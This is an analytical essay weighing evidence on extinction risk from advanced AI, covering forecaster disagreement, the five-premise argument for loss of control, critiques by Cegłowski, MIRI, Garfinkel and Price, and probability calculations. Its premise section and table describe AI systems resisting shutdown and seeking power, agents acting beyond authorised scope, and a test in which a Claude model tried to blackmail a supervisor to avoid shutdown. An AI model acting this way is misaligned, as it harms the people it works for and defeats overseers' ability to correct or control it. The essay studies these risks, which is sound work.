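People who work on AI safety disagree about how much the superforecasters' low estimates should change anyone's mind. Critics think they should change it very little. They think it makes sense to defer to people who have a good record in the exact subject, belong to a field such as mathematics that reliably selects people for being right, repeatedly make arguments that turn out to be correct, or are honest and far more intelligent than the listener. The critics think superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI. Superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress on tests, and they are selected mostly for good judgement about politics over short periods. Some critics have discussed AI with superforecasters and thought the superforecasters knew little about it.

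Defenders of superforecasters accept that the poor forecasts count against them, but question how much. They argue that the future of AI depends on regulation and how quickly businesses adopt it, as well as on the technology, and nobody has a track record in all three. When nobody can check the answers in a field, people have reason to distrust everyone's detailed models, including their own. The defenders also find it circular to dismiss superforecasters for reasoning badly about AI, because the critics use their own disputed views to decide what counts as good reasoning about AI. Ann and Beth, in Elga's example, could dismiss each other in the same way.

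The critics can partly answer the charge of circularity, because listeners have to use their own judgement to recognise a good argument from anyone, and ignoring obvious mistakes would be strange. But their evidence that superforecasters are ignorant consists of private conversations. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study spent a median of 80 hours on the question and could explain the other side's case, yet they hardly changed their views. Ignorance probably doesn't explain these sceptics' views, though it may explain those of many other superforecasters.

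A rough calculation shows how much the test scores could matter. Dividing the experts' probability for each of the four AI results by the superforecasters' gives ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. The results were not independent, since faster progress in AI generally would raise all four. If they had been, multiplying the ratios would give evidence of about 65 to 1 that the experts were the better guide. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3. The table averages the two groups' medians for extinction by 2100 (0.38 and 3 per cent), weighted by how much the reader trusts each group.

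| Reader's trust before the results | Estimate before | After one surprise (3 to 1) | After four independent surprises (65 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 9 to 1 for superforecasters | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.7% |

A reader who trusted both groups equally would at most double their estimate, however badly the superforecasters did. The scores change the estimate more for a reader who had relied almost entirely on superforecasters. Both rows also assume that skill at predicting test results carries over fully to predicting extinction. If none does, the estimates should not change.

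The two sides differ less in practice than in principle. The critics want people to state their independent impressions, and one defender suggests arguing from such an impression but acting partly on the outside view. They still disagree about which past cases to use. Superforecasters tend to start from how rarely new technologies have threatened humanity's survival. The critics reply that advanced AI would be more like a new and more capable species than another technology, and that less capable species have fared much worse in such encounters than humanity has with new technologies. A better score on MATH or MMLU would not settle which comparison to use, because that depends on what advanced AI systems could do and whether people could control them.

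## How do the two methods bear on the risk from advanced AI?

People who expect advanced AI to resemble a new and more capable species have to make an object-level argument about how capable systems would behave and how they would escape human control. Few people can check every step, so most also consider who accepts the argument, who rejects it and what each side stands to gain.

### The argument from mechanisms

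The web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked the argument in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), which he subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers him point by point. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.) AI Impacts has since listed ten arguments that AI threatens humanity, with objections to each. Combining MIRI's version with the one at the top of that list gives five premises:

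1. Companies will build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals without constant supervision.
2. Developers will not reliably give those systems goals that are compatible with human welfare.
3. A system can achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running and gains resources, so it will tend to resist being shut down and to seek power.
4. Such systems will become capable enough to succeed even when people oppose them.
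5. People will not notice the problem and correct it in time.

If all five are true, people lose control of their future to systems that do not share their aims.

Critics of the premise about goals say that a capable system need not pursue anything relentlessly. Cegłowski gives the example of his most brilliant roommate, who mostly lay around playing World of Warcraft. MIRI agrees that people don't maximise anything and hopes that engineers can build systems for limited tasks, but it points out that nobody has a commercial reason to develop a system that only plays video games. That answers Cegłowski's example but not the general objection, because a company can sell a system that finishes a customer's task and then stops.

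The best objection to the second premise has become stronger since 2017. A commenter on AI Impacts' list points out that today's models learn from human writing and then work as assistants, so they already have a sophisticated understanding of what people want. A defender of the premise can reply that a swindler also understands what people want. Experiments are needed to determine whether training makes a system care about people's wishes or only makes it good at predicting them.

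The premise about power depends on the system planning far ahead. MIRI's reasoning applies to systems that compare long-term plans by how much of some result each would produce. It is weaker for systems that complete short tasks and keep no aim from one to the next. For example, a program that translates a letter gains nothing by continuing to exist after it finishes.

Cegłowski doubts that intelligence brings power. He points out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, and that emus outmanoeuvred Australian soldiers with machine guns in the 1930s. MIRI replies that people are much easier to persuade than cats, and that anyone with an internet connection can trade shares, rent computers and hire people to do physical tasks. AI Impacts mentions a better objection, that humans dominate other animals because they share and store knowledge, not because each individual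 is clever. But AI systems can start with everything people have written down, and MIRI expects copies of a system to pass on what they learn almost at once.

Finally, people may correct faults as they appear. AI Impacts suggests that users could track which systems are trustworthy and make them compete for customers, much as they do with companies that are far more competent than any individual. This objection is strongest if AI improves gradually. If systems became vastly more capable within weeks, as MIRI thought possible, people would have little time to learn from small failures.

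The conclusion needs all five premises, but AI could lead to disaster in other ways even if some of them are false. AI Impacts also lists the possibilities that AI helps people make new weapons and that it gives a small group the power to impose a future everyone else would hate. It warns that its ten arguments often rely on the same evidence, so they are not ten independent reasons to worry. Someone who rejects the five premises should still give some probability to these other possibilities.

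### Which premises people can now observe

When Cegłowski gave his talk, the whole argument was about machines that did not exist. Some of it can now be observed. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR published reports on AI agents that had acted outside their authorised scope.

| Premise | What people have observed | What still rests on theory |
|---|---|---|
| Capable systems will pursue goals | Companies sell agents that complete long tasks with little supervision | Whether later systems will keep one goal across many tasks |
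| Developers will fail to set the right goals | Agents have done things that nobody authorised | Whether lasting goals caused this, and whether better training would prevent it |
| Systems will resist shutdown and seek power | In an artificial test, a Claude model tried to blackmail a supervisor to avoid being shut down | Whether systems would do this in ordinary use, and on a large scale |
| Systems will be able to overcome opposition | AI outperforms most people at some tasks, including persuasion | Whether any system could defeat an organised human response |
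| People will not correct the problem in time | People discovered the incidents now on record | Whether they would discover a system that hid its actions well |

These observations make the argument only somewhat more credible. The argument predicts that an agent will break a rule to finish its assigned task, but a critic would also expect this from an unreliable product, so the likelihood ratio is above 1 but not very large. The evidence about detection is limited in a different way, because it includes only incidents that somebody noticed, and nobody can count those that went unnoticed.

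The step from misbehaviour to a permanent loss of control is still theoretical. No experiment can safely test whether a system much more capable than people would defeat them. Readers depend on the kind of reasoning that misled Kelvin for this step.

### Judging the believers

Cegłowski thinks people should look at the believers as well as the argument. He asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who want help preparing humanity for a UFO's arrival. After an hour of conversation, their case seems irrefutable. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in the listener's experience suggests a cult. Cegłowski describes himself as incredibly easy to persuade, and cites Scott Alexander's essay on epistemic learned helplessness.

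He then describes what he sees as the equivalent of robes among people who fear superintelligence. They multiply enormous numbers of future lives by tiny probabilities until no other problem seems worth working on. They expect a godlike machine that might make people immortal, and they say that time is short and that they need money. They gain credibility with each other through outlandish ideas. Cegłowski also accuses technology leaders of imitating the machine they fear by manipulating people and seeking power.

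MIRI replies that such criticism is too easy to use against people who are right. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. MIRI credits the plant breeder Norman Borlaug with saving a billion lives, and he could not have predicted that result without sounding absurd. MIRI argues that a useful objection must work better against false claims than against true ones. It also repeats Yudkowsky's thesis that argument screens off authority.

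MIRI's test is a good one, and some of Cegłowski's evidence fails it. People who had discovered a real danger would also feel that time was short and ask for money, so these signs hardly distinguish a true warning from a false one. The charge that outlandish ideas earn credibility is more serious, because a group that rewards such ideas will produce more false ones than a group that rewards good criticism. MIRI disputes the charge, saying that wild ideas attract headlines but that researchers and funders pay more attention to careful work, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, though neither side gives figures.

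The Borlaug example weakens Cegłowski's case less than it appears to. Nearly everyone who promises to save a billion lives fails, so a listener with no other evidence would have been right to give Borlaug a low probability of success. That listener should have raised the estimate once Borlaug's wheat began to produce larger harvests. Listeners can ignore an argument's source only if they would notice a flaw in the argument, and Cegłowski says he cannot rely on himself to do that.

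Several of Cegłowski's complaints are about what believing in the danger from AI does to people. He worries that the tech industry ignores poverty and builds surveillance tools while it thinks about machines in the distant future. That criticism could be fair even if the danger were real.

### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky has probably spent more time on the danger from AI than anyone else, and by 2022 he was writing as though disaster were almost certain. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is intelligent and has thought about the subject for a long time. He gave six examples:

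- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and thought it would probably lead to human extinction.
- In 2001 he expected his institute's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In the 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a small team with little computing power writing an AI that would reprogram itself and suddenly transform the world.
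- By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50 per cent, although Garfinkel thinks his arguments still had important gaps.
- In 2016 he gave a prominent place to "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising a single quantity. Critics reply that the theorem says little about what an AI system will actually do.
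- As far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller review would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists, formed an impression, and picked the examples that came to mind first. He conceded that he had not shown how to weigh these misses against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject, so his main conclusion was "importantly under-supported". He also said he might drop the example about coherence arguments.

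The selection matters as much here as it did for the laboratory that published one good test out of five. Many people who have written about technology for 25 years have probably made six bad predictions, and a reader who hasn't also seen Yudkowsky's good predictions cannot tell whether his record is worse than theirs.

The examples also differ in quality. Critics objected that Yudkowsky had long disowned what he wrote as a very young man, and that he had called the 2001 forecast only a guess that depended on funding. One critic compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad school essay. Garfinkel answered that few people of that age conclude that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to prevent it. He considers the old prediction relevant because it closely resembles the current one. The 2008 example is more recent but harder to score. Large amounts of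 data and computing power have clearly been central to progress in AI, contrary to what Yudkowsky expected, but some researchers still think a sudden jump in ability is to come.

In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the method itself. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that cautious people mostly have clean records because they never made a large claim. Scoring people this way also favours those who report their all-things-considered views over those who report independent impressions. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but he would correct for that and still give his opinion a lot of weight, mainly in deciding which ideas to take seriously.

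Garfinkel replied that an original thinker is not necessarily a reliable source of probabilities. The first person to take an idea seriously may be attached to it, or may have believed it before the evidence justified it. Another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, showed why the exact figure can matter. Work to prevent a pandemic from destroying humanity is useful only if AI does not destroy humanity first. Someone who thinks AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of doing so should value that work at a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be worth, while someone who puts the chance at 50 per cent should value it at half.

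Ngo and Garfinkel are partly answering different questions. A researcher looking for neglected problems can learn a lot from Yudkowsky without accepting his numbers, but a donor choosing between AI and pandemics needs the numbers. Garfinkel's list gives the donor a reason not to accept that catastrophe is nearly certain just because Yudkowsky says so, but it is not evidence that AI is safe. Garfinkel's own estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was a low-to-middling single-digit percentage, which he described as extremely high.

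### Sceptics have records too

A reader who marks Yudkowsky down for bad predictions should apply the same standard to his opponents. Superforecasters, who are among the less worried groups, badly underestimated AI's test scores. Hanson was more accurate than Yudkowsky about the importance of data and computing power, but he also praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end.

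In his talk, Cegłowski was right that progress was coming from putting huge amounts of data into fairly simple neural networks. But he argued that an AI would need a childhood, and that people would have to look after it for decades before it could do them much harm. MIRI answered that a machine can gather experience much faster than a person. By its estimate, a system trained on one year of data from Britain's National Health Service would have the equivalent of 50,000 years of a doctor's experience. In the decade since, AI systems have gone from simple voice assistants to agents that can break into other computers, so the comparison with childhood now looks mistaken. Cegłowski also called the risk from AI "completely inaccessible to experiment". That was a fair description in 2016, but at least some premises of the argument for the risk can now be tested.

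Academic specialists are not a neutral standard either. A commenter on AI Impacts' list recalls that AI experts mostly dismissed the idea of human-level AI, and says that only five years earlier one could have argued that almost all of them rejected the danger. AI Impacts includes expert opinion among its ten arguments, but objects that, to its knowledge, no relevant group has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

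The most eminent researchers disagree about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could destroy humanity, and LeCun has dismissed the fear. Their credentials cannot settle the dispute, and a two-to-one majority among people with such similar backgrounds is weak evidence. The split does show that the danger is neither obvious to everyone who understands the technology nor a fantasy that only outsiders believe.

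### Who gains from a warning?

In 2026 some of the most prominent warnings came from people inside the companies that build AI. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI systems across the industry were beginning to improve themselves. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him. The same month, according to NDTV, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested and warned that AI could kill all humans.

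Critics have long suspected that warnings about advanced AI benefit the companies that build it. An editorial in *Nature*, discussed in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), claimed that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Price is a philosopher who helped to run two research centres at Cambridge on the risks and future of AI. He replies that anyone whose work or profits would suffer if others took the danger seriously also has a motive to question the character of the people who warn of it.

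The suspicion fits some warnings better than others. A claim that AI is powerful may attract investors, but a wish to weaken the case for regulation does not easily explain why OpenAI was asking for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in September 2026. A more plausible motive is that rules and slowdowns might hurt smaller rivals more than the leading companies. But a company that slows down also delays its own income, and one that calls its product dangerous gives regulators and lawyers a statement they can use against it.

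Reassuring claims need the same treatment. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down. His company would lose money in a slowdown, so he would have a reason to say this whether or not the danger was real. Researchers who study the risk of extinction depend on grants from people who fear it, while researchers who study present harms such as surveillance compete with them for attention and money.

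For both warnings and reassurances, it helps to ask what the speaker gave up by making the statement. Amodei's essay committed Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators but not to slowing down alone, so the company gave up much less than it would have by pausing. Coxon gave up shares, so it is hard to believe he was trying to raise their price. He was fairly clearly sincere, but he could still be wrong. The large AI companies employ thousands of people, and a few would probably leave with a warning even if the danger were small. A reader would learn more from knowing how many well-placed colleagues shared his view, including those who stayed and those who left without saying anything.

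### Does "AI is different" escape every base rate?

When sceptics point to earlier technologies that people managed to control, believers often reply that AI is different. *But AI is Different*, a guest essay in a policy newsletter by a friend of the newsletter's writer, says that arguments about the danger of AI depend on this premise. In one of its examples, sceptics say that rulers have controlled unwilling populations for thousands of years, and believers answer that those populations were human and had limited power. In another, sceptics say that shortages of computing power will slow down self-improvement, and believers answer that a more capable system would find a way round them.

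The essay objects that no observation could count against this premise. Believers can exclude superintelligence from any class of past cases, assume that enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle, and add whatever further differences their argument needs. The essay also points out that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, despite having full archives. If people can't explain past events, they should expect to do even worse at predicting an unprecedented machine.

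A commenter on the essay, who describes itself as an AI agent and declares its stake in the question, argues that the point applies equally to sceptics, because classing AI with earlier technologies also requires judging that the relevant causes are the same. If nobody can justify a confident choice of class, the commenter says, we should be very uncertain, and great uncertainty about a possible catastrophe is a reason for caution. This is a good reply to a sceptic who is sure that nothing will happen, but not to one who only asks believers to be less sure.

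Believers can meet the complaint by saying what would prove them wrong. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) comes close to the pattern the essay describes, since it expects self-improving AI to overturn sceptics' calculations of what AI cannot do. But it says the self-improvement will begin within two to ten years, so people will be able to tell if it is wrong. MIRI named five propositions and said giving up any of them would make it much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. One was that AI could improve itself in a loop that doubles its abilities in closer to weeks than years.

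A believer in the risk should also say which comparison is affected by a difference between AI and past cases. An AI system, unlike a prisoner, can copy itself, which is a good reason not to estimate the chance of controlling AI from the history of prisons. It is not a reason to ignore the record of forecasts by people who were sure that a new technology would soon change everything, because that record concerns human forecasters, who are much the same as before.

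### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that officials should not use estimates such as a 10 per cent chance of extinction caused by AI. A forecaster could justify a probability with a record of similar events, as insurers do, or with a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor think that neither exists for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and the two describe the resulting figures as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". Nor can anyone test whether a forecaster is good at predicting such an event. They recommend policies that would help across a wide range of estimates.

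Molly Hickman (2024) defends probability estimates in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, so she too has an interest in them. She argues that probabilities make people accountable, because others can later check who was right about the progress of AI, and that they work well alongside scenarios and other tools. Her argument holds for near-term forecasts but applies less to extinction, since people's short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no connection to their long-term estimates.

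Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government should not treat 10 per cent as a measurement. But figures too unreliable to justify restrictions cannot show that restrictions are unnecessary either. Even their own approach needs rough probabilities. They remark that governments do not worry much about an alien invasion. Officials ignore that risk because they judge it very unlikely, although nobody has a record or a tested theory for it either.

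### A low bar for investigation

Price argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests the slogan "big bang, low bar" because he thinks even well-qualified commentators forget this principle.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Six months before its last flight in January 1986, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail and kill people. The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Their company recommended a delay, but withdrew the recommendation after NASA officials objected. The seals failed and all seven astronauts died. NASA's managers had said they aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 flights, while the agency's engineers thought the real risk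 was nearer one in 100.

Price accepts that the cases differ. Boisjoly's team had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has yet built the AI systems that people fear most. But eight billion lives are at stake with AI, compared with seven people in Boisjoly's case. Price proposes the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. Even at that level, the expected loss would be 800 lives. Since some leading researchers put the risk from AI far higher, he thinks it reckless to dismiss their warnings as fearmongering.

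One danger is that anyone could then get attention by describing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the warning has to come from people with relevant expertise, and that the probabilities they give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Another problem is that *Challenger* is famous because the engineers were right. To learn how often such warnings are correct, we would also need to count the launches that engineers opposed but that went well.

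That count matters much more when deciding whether to stop a project than when deciding whether to investigate a warning. Examining some rubber seals is a small expense compared with losing a shuttle and its crew, so it can be worth doing even if most warnings are false. A long halt to AI research would be expensive and might delay useful medicines, so it needs stronger evidence. Price makes a good case that governments should pay for investigation, but his principle does not cover what they should do if the investigation is inconclusive.

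### An illustrative calculation

The formula that Ord and colleagues use for safety reports can bring these kinds of evidence together. The figures here are only illustrative. Suppose the argument from mechanisms, if it is sound, makes a catastrophe 40 per cent likely. (It would not make one certain, because luck or a political decision might still prevent it.) One reader thinks the argument has a 20 per cent chance of being sound, and puts the risk at 1 per cent if it is not. Another thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, and puts the risk otherwise at 5 per cent. Their answers are

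0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 1% = 8.8%, and

0.70 × 40% + 0.30 × 5% = 29.5%.

The first reader therefore ends up at about 9 per cent and the second at about 30.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Risk otherwise 1% | Risk otherwise 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 8.8% | 12.0% |
| 70% | 28.3% | 29.5% |

The two readers' answers differ mostly because they disagree about how likely the argument is to be sound. If the first reader kept the 1 per cent risk from other causes but raised the chance of soundness to 70 per cent, the answer would rise from 8.8 to 28.3 per cent. The risk from other causes matters more for someone who gives the argument only a 2 per cent chance of being sound. Raising that risk from 1 to 5 per cent would then roughly triple the answer.

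Each kind of evidence belongs in a particular place in the formula.

| Evidence | What it should change |
|---|---|
| Objections to the premises, and observations of how agents behave | The chance that the argument is sound |
| How often theoretical arguments about untested systems have failed | The chance that the argument is sound |
| How well people could respond if the premises were true | The 40 per cent |
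| The records and interests of believers and sceptics | How far their opinions should move the chance of soundness, for a reader who relies on them |
| The history of other technologies, and other ways in which AI could cause a disaster | The risk if the argument is unsound |
| The size of the possible loss | None of the probabilities, only what people should do about the result |

A reader can easily count the same evidence twice in the formula. For example, they might study the premises, find that the argument relies too much on a sudden jump in ability, and lower their estimate of the chance that it is sound. They might then lower it again because Garfinkel says that Yudkowsky relied too much on sudden jumps.

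Price's low bar applies to the final estimate. Both readers' estimates are far above one in 10 million, and so is the estimate of a reader who gives the argument only a 2 per cent chance. All three could agree that the danger deserves investigation while disagreeing about whether to slow AI development.
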